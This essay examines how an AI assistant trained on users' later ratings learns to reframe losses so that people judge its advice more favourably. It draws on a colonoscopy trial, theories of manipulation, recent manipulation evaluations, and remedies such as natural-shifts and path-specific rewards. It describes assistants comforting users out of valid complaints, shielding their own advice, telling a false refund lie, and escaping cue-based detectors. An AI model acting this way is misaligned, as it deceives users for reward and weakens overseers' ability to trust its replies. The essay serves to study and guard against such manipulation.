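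Reply A could stop her from checking by making money matter less to her or by improving her opinion of the assistant. In the first case, if lost euros now count for a third of what they did, as when the weight fell from 0.6 to 0.2, the 450 euros feel like 150, and checking no longer seems worth an afternoon. In the second, if she now thinks that only 10% of the assistant's recommendations would suit her badly, she expects to save 0.1 × 0.5 × 3,000 = 150 euros.

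She skips the conversation in both cases, but she is clearly mistaken only in the second, where the true share of bad recommendations is still 30%. In the first, she may have come to care less about money, in which case skipping is reasonable by her new standard. But skipping is a mistake if the calm wears off when the next bill arrives. The numbers are invented, and with some other numbers the reply would do no harm. For example, if checking took ten minutes, which she values at 20 euros, she would do it either way.

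Distress can also lead people to draw the wrong lesson from an event. After a week of bad sleep, Mara might decide that all courses are swindles and turn down one that would suit her, just as some people stop driving after a car accident. A reframing that calmed her down would then improve her next choice. A person who is exhausted or ashamed may also avoid looking into what went wrong until she feels some relief.

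It is useful to ask whether a reframing preserves the lesson of an event while easing the pain. Mara's conclusion with the imagined therapist, that she does all right when she checks with someone who knows, would comfort her and also prompt her to call someone. "You now know what to avoid" seems to do the same, but it doesn't say what to avoid. She might think it means sales jobs, when it would be more useful to avoid paying for a course based on one conversation.

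### A longer procedure that people remembered as milder

In these examples, people feel better but make worse decisions. A medical trial from Toronto is harder to judge. Patients remembered an unpleasant experience as less unpleasant and may have made better decisions as a result, but they didn't know what the doctors had done.

People who look back on a painful episode judge it mostly by its worst moment and its end, and its length counts for little. Psychologists call this the peak-end rule. Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, used it to make patients' memories of a bowel examination less unpleasant. They randomly assigned 682 patients to an ordinary colonoscopy or to one in which the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it, which is uncomfortable but less so than the earlier part of the procedure.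 Patients rated their pain every minute from 0 to 10 and, once the sedatives had worn off, rated their total discomfort on a similar scale. The researchers then used billing records to track who returned for another colonoscopy over a median of 5.3 years.

| | Ordinary procedure | Extended procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Worst pain | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Average pain | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Pain in the last three minutes | 2.5 | 1.7 |
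| Length in minutes | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Remembered discomfort | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Returned for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

The doctors changed the event itself, so this isn't strictly reframing. But the change affected how patients judged it afterwards, in a direction that would raise a later rating.

People often describe the trial as one in which patients suffered more and remembered less. The extra suffering follows from the design but doesn't appear in the measurements. Resting the instrument for longer can only add discomfort to a given patient's total. If three more minutes hurt as much as the last minutes did on average, they would add 3 × 1.7, or about 5, to a total of roughly 3.7 × 26.8 = 99. Variation between patients, whose procedures differed in length by a quarter of an hour, could easily hide a difference that small, and the measured averages slightly favour the extended group.

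The effect on return visits is also less certain than the effect on memory. Chance could easily explain the difference between return rates of 48% and 53%. After the researchers adjusted for earlier colonoscopies, the reason for the examination and what it found, the odds of returning were 41% higher in the extended group (plausible range 2% to 96%). The benefit came from patients who were otherwise unlikely to return. Of these, 43% came back after the extended procedure and 32% after the ordinary one, or one extra return for every nine patients. Among the rest, the extension made no difference (72% against 71%).

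Whether returning was the right decision depends on the patient. Redelmeier and colleagues point out that not everyone needs a second colonoscopy and that they didn't know what each patient's doctor had advised. The case for returning is strongest for people who had the first one because of blood in their stool. Of these, 63% returned after the extended procedure and 36% after the ordinary one, though the groups were small. For someone who needs the examination, a memory that makes it easier to go back is worth a few minutes of mild discomfort.

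An earlier experiment relied on the same quirk of memory. Volunteers held a hand in painfully cold 14°C water for a minute. On another occasion they did the same, then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which most still found painful. When they could choose which to repeat, most chose the longer one, accepting more pain for only a slightly better memory of it. Memory changed in the same way in both studies, and a rating taken after either would have gone up, but the next decision was better in one and worse in the other.

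The colonoscopy patients gave written consent to take part in research, but no one ever told them which group they were in or whether the doctor had done anything different. They were asked to report their pain every minute partly to distract them from the change, and the staff stayed in position as if nothing had happened. An ethics committee approved this for a trial, where patients who know which treatment they got can bias the result, a concern that would not apply to routine care.

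Armitage (2025), in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*, argues that doctors would wrong patients by secretly prolonging a procedure so that they remember it as less unpleasant, even if this were for the sake of their health. He accepts that doctors needn't explain everything, such as why a patient mustn't eat before surgery. But he thinks they should explain whatever the patient is likely to find significant, including extra minutes of discomfort with no immediate medical benefit. He also denies that the practice is a harmless nudge, since patients can't refuse something they don't know about. He adds that doctors can't excuse the discomfort as a side effect, because they are using it to improve how patients remember the procedure.

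The obvious remedy is to ask the patient beforehand. A doctor could say, "We can leave the instrument in place for a couple of minutes at the end. It makes the procedure a little longer, but people tend to remember it as less unpleasant." Armitage worries that knowing this might weaken the effect, as it might weaken a placebo, and he calls for research. The effect might persist, because the last minutes would still hurt less than the earlier ones whatever the patient knew. Many patients would probably agree, especially if they dread the next appointment. If telling patients did remove the effect, the doctor would need another way to get them to come back, such as better pain relief at the worst moment.

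### Judging the next decision

These cases suggest that, on average, a reframing should leave the person's next decision of the same kind at least as good as it would otherwise have been. For Mara, that decision is choosing a course, or choosing whose advice to trust about one, and the comparison is between her choice after reply A and the choice she would have made had the assistant only sympathised.

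Whether a decision was good should be judged by a standard that the reframing can't change. If a researcher asks Mara afterwards how happy she is with her second course, the assistant could reframe that judgment too. It would be better to have her write down what she needs before she chooses, and then check the choice against that list and the price. Liang and colleagues scored purchases in much the same way in their shopping experiment. The researcher should also judge the decision by what Mara could have known at the time, because a careful choice sometimes turns out badly.

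Nobody can observe Mara both with and without reply A, so researchers would have to compare groups. They could give people real money to spend on, say, a phone contract, have an assistant advise them, and arrange for some to get a contract that lacks something they need. They would then randomly assign people to three groups. In the first, the assistant would reframe the result. In the second, it would have an equally long and friendly conversation limited to sympathy and facts, a comparison the breakup trial lacked. The third group would have no conversation. Everyone would rate the original advice.

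A few weeks later, all three groups would choose another contract. They could take the assistant's recommendation or spend ten minutes comparing the options themselves. The researchers would know which contract suited each person's written needs. The reframing would pass if the people who received it felt better and chose as well as the other groups. It would fail if they felt better and rated the advice more highly but took the next bad recommendation without checking, even if their ratings were sincere.

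A small study could easily miss this harm. Finding no significant difference doesn't show that people chose equally well, so the researchers would have to decide beforehand how large a drop in good choices they could tolerate. Suppose 60% of people choose a suitable contract without reframing, and reframing doesn't change that. The researchers would need about 380 people in each group, more than the 254 in the whole breakup trial, to have an 80% chance of ruling out a drop of ten percentage points. For the same chance of ruling out a drop of five points, they would need about 1,500 per group.

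A developer has far more users than that and, with their consent, could randomly vary the replies they get, then check whether they filed a complaint before the deadline or asked for a second opinion before their next purchase. These records are cruder evidence than a staged experiment, because if Mara missed the deadline, she may have forgotten or sensibly decided that the complaint wasn't worth the trouble.

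Some people, such as the grieving widower, will never face a similar decision again. The criterion then gives no grounds for objection, and relief matters a great deal. But even a distant event can affect a choice someone still has to make. An old woman who watches a tender film about the brother she fell out with might write to him, or she might feel at peace and never write.

The criterion can also be too strict. Someone who hasn't slept properly for a month might reasonably accept a slightly worse choice of course next year in exchange for sleeping now, just as people take painkillers that can hide a problem needing attention. But that decision is theirs, and they can only make it if somebody tells them that the comfort may leave them less careful next time.

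## The assistant's incentive: whether it would say the same with no rating at stake

Two assistants send Mara reply A, "you now know what to avoid". Experienced counsellors trained the first by choosing replies they thought would help people stuck on a loss they couldn't recover. The second learned from users' later ratings, and it sends reply A because similar replies have raised those ratings. Either way, Mara reads the same true sentence, sleeps equally well and runs the same risk of missing the complaint deadline. Both assistants would therefore score the same if judged on accuracy or on what she does next.

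The difference between the two assistants matters to the next user, even if it may not matter to Mara's welfare. Suppose that of every 100 people who come back with a regret, 70 would do best to let it go and 30 have good reason to complain. The first assistant comforts the 70 and tells the 30 to complain, while the second comforts all 100.

An inspector who thinks the two kinds of assistant equally likely learns little from Mara's chat. One comforting reply moves the odds to 1:0.7 in favor of the second kind, a probability of about 59%. If the inspector reads ten chats picked at random and finds comfort in all of them, the odds rise to 1/0.7¹⁰, or about 35 to 1. A single chat in which the assistant told the user to complain would rule out the second kind. These numbers are invented, and real assistants are less consistent, but an inspector can still detect the incentive across many replies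 when one reply doesn't reveal it.

### Why the source of a sentence might matter

Robert Noggle holds that a manipulator tries to put someone into a faulty mental state, such as an unsupported belief or an emotion that doesn't suit the situation. Whether the state is faulty depends on what the manipulator thinks the other person should believe or feel. A mother who tells her son to feel guilty about forgetting his sister's birthday isn't manipulating him if she thinks guilt is the right response, even if she is too strict. But she is if she thinks the birthday is trivial and mentions it to make him feel guilty so that he'll mow the lawn.

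On this account, the first assistant's reply is innocent as long as the counsellors thought the fee was taking up too much of Mara's attention. The second assistant's reply is harder to judge. That assistant would have learned to dwell on the fee if doing so had raised its ratings. Its training included no view of how much attention the fee deserves, so it's odd to accuse it of trying to move her away from the right amount.

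Michael Klenk's account fits the second assistant better. He counts an influence as manipulative if it aims to be effective and isn't explained by an aim to reveal reasons to the other person. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) applies this to a fraudster who uses AI to write a message, seemingly from a child in distress, to get a worried parent to send money. The fraudster doesn't care whether the parent has a good reason to pay. The paper treats AI that developers tune for effective influence as a future possibility, and training on later ratings comes close to that. Reply A does give Mara a reason, since she did learn something, but the second assistant would have sent her whatever raised the score.

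Klenk's criterion may be too broad. A therapist who speaks slowly to calm a frightened client isn't revealing reasons, nor is a friend who hugs a widower. Perhaps the criterion should cover only attempts to change what someone thinks, such as reply A.

Other definitions don't consider the sender's incentives. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) calls an output manipulative if it is likely to change people's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by exploiting their biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage their decision-making. Under this definition, two identical replies to the same person are judged the same way, whatever incentives produced them. This suits an evaluator who has only transcripts, but it gives them no reason to ask why the assistant keeps offering the same comfort.

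*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sorts possible definitions of manipulation along four axes. (Micah Carroll also led the 2024 paper about Bob and Diana.) A system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour raises its reward in training. It has intent if it can be understood as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. Covertness is how unaware the person is of the attempt to change them, and harm is whether the attempt leaves them worse off. The two assistants compare as follows.

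| | Trained by counsellors | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive to improve Mara's view of the advice | None from her rating | Yes |
| Intent | To be checked from its behaviour | To be checked from its behaviour |
| Covertness | Low, if she knows it is there to console her | Higher, because she doesn't know what ratings do |
| Harm from this one reply | The same | The same |

Carroll, Chan and colleagues expect training incentives to cause a significant share of the manipulation that AI systems learn in practice. But they don't think an incentive is sufficient for manipulation, because a system may never learn to act on it. They don't think it is necessary either, because an untrained program that produced words at random could, very rarely, produce a manipulative speech.

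### Whether software can have a motive

One objection is that Noggle and Klenk were writing about people. The mother wants the lawn mowed, but a language model produces likely words and wants nothing from Mara, so on this view it makes no sense to accuse it of manipulation.

The company behind the slot machine does have motives, though, and engineers can describe what a machine's design rewards without assuming it has a mind. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) draw a system's decisions, the things they affect and its reward as points joined by arrows. The diagram shows what the system could benefit from observing or controlling. In Mara's case, arrows run from the reply to her judgement, then to her rating, then to the training reward, so the assistant can gain by changing her judgement. If the developer stops using the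 rating in training, the last arrow disappears. The reply still affects Mara, but the assistant is no longer rewarded for that effect.

Intent is harder to establish. Carroll, Chan and colleagues discuss a definition modelled on criminal law. Under it, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. Mara's assistant could have said something else, and the rating is used in its training as a reward. It is unclear whether the assistant foresees the rating, because nobody can simply look up what a language model expects. Carroll, Chan and colleagues also stress that speaking of a system's intent doesn't relieve its designers of responsibility.

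Lawyers can also use "intent" in a modest sense. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) argues that intent, which it connects with the Act's word "purposefully", doesn't require human powers of reasoning. It separates systems that manipulate by chance from those that do so systematically to bring about some outcome. On this view, the question is how an assistant behaves, including what it does when the outcome is no longer rewarded.

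### Testing with the rating removed

An assistant passes the incentive test if it would offer the same reframing when no rating depended on it. The simplest version of the test is to tell the assistant in half of its conversations that no rating will follow. If it comforts people less often in that half, it fails.

Passing proves much less, because a model can learn a habit from ratings without being able to tell when one is coming, and the habit may persist when no rating is at stake. In a better test, the developer would train two copies of one model on the same conversations, leaving the later ratings out for one copy, and then have both answer the same users.

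If the copy trained on ratings reframes more, it may still have learned something good, since users' ratings can teach an assistant which words console people. That depends on who gets the extra comfort, so the developer could have counsellors sort the cases beforehand, without seeing any replies, into people who can still act on what happened and people who can't. Extra comfort would be welcome for the widower but a bad sign for people with an open complaint.

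Another check keeps the training fixed and changes whose advice failed. Half the test users would say the assistant had given them the bad advice, and the other half would say a rival company's chatbot had. If the assistant calls the advice poor in 75% of the rival's cases and 30% of its own, it is protecting itself, even if everything it says is true. This check is easy to run, and it doesn't require deciding how much comfort is right, because the right amount should be about the same for both groups.

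The assistant should also offer interpretations that lower its own rating, because some users judge its advice too favorably. A man may blame himself for following advice from the assistant that no sensible adviser would have given, or credit the assistant for a good investment that was mostly luck. A good coach would correct either mistake. An assistant whose reframings almost always make its own advice look better fails this check even if it never lies.

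These checks need to cover people in distress and people who depend heavily on the assistant, since Williams and colleagues' model learned to treat a susceptible 2% of users differently from everyone else. They also work best when the assistant can't tell it is being tested.

### Counting manipulative replies and measuring their effects

Published evaluations mostly look for manipulative phrases in a model's replies or measure whether people change their minds. The largest to do both is Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). It covers nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, using the company's own Gemini 3 Pro.

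The researchers separated two kinds of harm. Process harm comes from the method itself, because manipulation undermines a person's reasoning whether or not it succeeds. Outcome harm occurs when the person adopts a belief or makes a choice that is bad for them. They estimated process harm by counting manipulative cues in the model's replies, and outcome harm by tracking changes in people's views and actions. Since it would be unethical to cause people real harm, they used low-stakes choices as a stand-in.

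Participants rated their view from 0 to 100 on a public policy, on how to split an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or on which of two invented food supplements to take. One group then read cards that favoured one side. The other two groups had a conversation of at least five exchanges with the model, which had a hidden goal of moving them in one direction. The model had instructions to use particular manipulative cues with one of these groups, and only the goal and instructions not to deceive with the other. Afterwards people could act on their view, for example by signing a petition or donating part of a bonus of about three dollars.

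A second language model searched the policy conversations for eight cues, including appeals to guilt and fear, false promises, and false urgency. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when the first model had instructions to use them, and in 8.8% when it had only the goal. The higher rate often made no measurable difference to the result.

| Topic | Chats compared with cards | Effect of adding instructions to manipulate |
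|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both chats changed views and petition-signing more | No significant difference |
| Finance | Both chats changed views and investment of a bonus more | More people became surer of their existing view; otherwise no significant difference |
| Health | The chat with only a goal strengthened fewer views than the cards | More people switched sides |

Part of the explanation is that some cues seem to backfire. People whose conversations contained appeals to fear or guilt, two of the most common cues, were less likely to shift toward the model's position, while people whose conversations included disparagement of some group or attempts to make them doubt their surroundings were more likely to. These are correlations, and the researchers didn't correct them for the number of comparisons they made. The model may also have persuaded people mainly with arguments, which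 it gave in both chats. Akbulut and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the amount of factual information was one of the main things that made an AI persuasive.

A count of cues would miss reply A, which makes no threat, promise or appeal to guilt. Reply B might count as a false promise. Every chat in the study had a hidden goal, so the study can't show how much the goal itself contributed.

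*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of GPT-4o with and without a hidden aim. In the study, 1,035 people in the United States and Britain asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. Four groups talked to a version with a hidden aim, which was harmful for two groups and beneficial for the other two. Within each pair, one version tailored its replies to the person's profile. Two more groups talked to a version with no hidden aim. Before and after five to ten exchanges, people rated a related statement from 0 to 100, for example that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the risk is high.

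Participants' ratings moved by 15.7 points on average. That figure ignores direction and includes the groups with no hidden aim, so it doesn't measure the size of the manipulation. A better measure is the odds of moving towards the harmful belief, which were twice as high (odds ratio 2.01) when the hidden aim was harmful. In a smaller run with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 115 people's ratings moved by 15.8 points on average. The study didn't follow anyone beyond the session.

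Shen and colleagues tried nine scores from existing tools for detecting manipulation or persuasion. Eight had no significant relation to how far a person's belief moved. The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of 0.14, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. Language models that read the whole conversation and predicted the person's new rating did better, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.46, though their predictions were typically off by about 15 points.

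A small check within the study suggests looking at whole conversations rather than single replies. Two trained people who read samples of the conversations agreed only moderately about which tactic a given reply used (0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement) but well about how far a whole conversation pursued a hidden aim (0.80). The second figure comes from only 17 conversations, but it fits the inspector's experience with Mara's assistant, where the direction of the conversation was easier to see than the fault in any one sentence.

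In both studies, the researchers wrote the hidden aim into the model's instructions, so they knew what to look for. Smith and colleagues did the same in their experiment with warnings, which adapted Shen and colleagues' design. An aim that a model has learned from ratings isn't written in its instructions, so an evaluator who doesn't already suspect it needs the comparisons described above.

### Changing what training rewards

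A developer could also try to remove the incentive. One way is to score the assistant by the judgement the person would have reached without it. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues call this the natural-shifts reward:

U = Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | no influence) × R(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁ | θ).

For each step, the developer lists the cognitive states θ Mara might have been in had the assistant done nothing, works out how she would score the step in each state, and averages the scores, weighted by how likely each state was. Unlike with the final-reward objective, the assistant can't change these scores by influencing Mara, because they come from a version of her that never talked to it.

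Suppose that, on her own, Mara would still have given money a weight of 0.6 after a month. Besides replies A and B, the assistant could help her write a complaint that recovers 2,000 of the 3,000 euros. That cuts the loss to a third, so money scores −1.33 instead of −4.

| What the assistant does | Mara's later rating | Score by the judgement she would have reached alone |
|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | −1.8 | −1.8 |
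| Reply A, "you now know what to avoid" | +0.4 | −1.8 |
| Reply B, the false refund | 0.0 | −1.8 |
| Helps her recover 2,000 euros | −0.2 | −0.2 |

Training on her later rating rewards the comforting sentence, and even the lie, more than getting most of her money back. The natural-shifts reward favours the refund and is zero for both the comforting sentence and the lie.

But this objective also gives no reward to a counsellor whose patient work over the same month brought Mara to +0.4 for good reasons. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that using it means giving up on helping people become wiser than they would have been anyway. It can even penalise good help. The man who quarrelled with his brother would have stayed annoyed without therapy, so the objective scores the therapist's unwelcome question by that annoyance. Diana's trainer would lose 100 points for every nudge, because she would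 have stayed on the couch without the trainer.

The developer also has to estimate what Mara would have thought without the assistant by looking at people like her who didn't use it, which gives only an average. That alternative isn't neutral, since she might have spent the month with a bitter friend or reading the course provider's advertising.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a more general method. They call part of the world "delicate" if it's hard to say what it should be like and easy to harm by acting on it deliberately. A person's political beliefs may be an example. The developer then removes the path that runs from the AI's action through the delicate part to the reward. If *Z* is the delicate part, the action *a* gets the score

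U(*a*, *Z* as it would have been under a default action),

so whatever *a* does to *Z* earns nothing.

Their example is an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way is worth 1 point. The short way is worth 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects the 10 points. The researchers treat the person's position as delicate and score every plan as if the person were still on the path, so the short way is worth nothing and the agent takes the long one. If the person has fallen in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way.

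For Mara, the delicate part would be how much weight she gives to money. The assistant would earn credit for the refund, which changes her bank balance, but none for reply A. If she came to terms with the loss on her own, the assistant could respond to her new view, but it would gain nothing by causing it.

Removing the incentive to change people's judgements doesn't stop an assistant from changing them. The researchers tested the method on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users grew more interested in whatever they saw. Users' preferences still drifted, though less than under ordinary training, and the recommendations stayed about as accurate. Even a recommender that chose at random changed preferences somewhat. The method is therefore safe only if the delicate part is also stable, meaning that it resists accidental pushes. The researchers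 compare this to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure but survives fumbling. Speer and colleagues' experiments suggest that judgements of the past may not be that stable. An assistant that had merely picked up a consoling manner from its training text could still talk Mara out of her complaint.

Therapy would clearly suffer, since nearly all its benefit comes through the client's beliefs and feelings. Carroll, Chan and colleagues make the same point about a program that orders maths exercises, which exists to change what students believe about maths and would be useless with no incentive to do so. A developer might try treating only Mara's opinion of the assistant's advice as delicate, leaving her distress as something to improve, but the weight on money in her sum affects both her opinion and her distress.

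The last remedy is to have one assistant give the advice being rated and another help the user afterwards. When Mara comes back upset, the assistant that recommended the course would hand her to a second one. Her rating of the advice would train only the first assistant, which would not console her, so the second would gain nothing by improving her opinion of the advice. The incentive would return if the developer pooled the two assistants' ratings, or if both were copies of one model that learned from all the ratings.

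One drawback of separation is that Mara has to tell her story again. If the second assistant learns from her rating of its consolation, it has an incentive to make her think well of that consolation, which is a smaller version of the same problem. If it gets no rating, it isn't rewarded for consoling her well. The first assistant also isn't rewarded for admitting its mistake, which may be the most useful thing anyone could say to her.

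A related proposal, decoupled approval, asks the person to judge a different reply from the one the assistant sent, so that a reply can't influence its own rating. Farquhar and colleagues treat it as a special case of their method. It is less suited to therapy, because people would be judging help they haven't had. The man with the brother would have said no if asked in advance whether a therapist should raise his own part in the quarrel.

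### How therapists are paid and supervised

Human therapists don't pass a strict incentive test either. Most charge by the session or draw a salary, and those who charge by the session earn more if clients keep coming. Clients who like their therapist also recommend them to friends. People don't generally conclude from these incentives that therapy is manipulation.

A therapist and an assistant trained on ratings differ partly in how closely their reward depends on what they say. A therapist gets the same fee whether she tells Mara "you learned something" or "the advice was poor." The assistant is more like a salesman whose commission depends on each sentence, and training adjusts what it says over millions of conversations.

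Therapy providers can also be paid by results, as in England, where the NHS has tied part of the payment for its talking-therapy services to outcomes, including patients' scores on depression and anxiety questionnaires. This rewards clinics for helping people, but it also gives them a reason to prefer patients who will recover quickly, or to give the questionnaires on a day when the patient feels well. The scores do at least depend on symptoms such as poor sleep, appetite changes and worry, rather than on whether the patient forgives the clinic.

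The other difference is supervision. Professional bodies commonly expect therapists to discuss their cases regularly with another practitioner, and trainees may have to bring recordings. A supervisor who heard a therapist console a client about bad advice the therapist had given would ask whether the remark had relieved the client's discomfort or the therapist's. The therapist might not know at first, but might find out by trying to answer.

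An assistant's own account of its reasons is weak evidence, so its supervisor would have to rely on the transcripts, the complaint deadlines, and what the assistant says when someone else gave the bad advice. The supervisor's own pay also shouldn't rise with the ratings.
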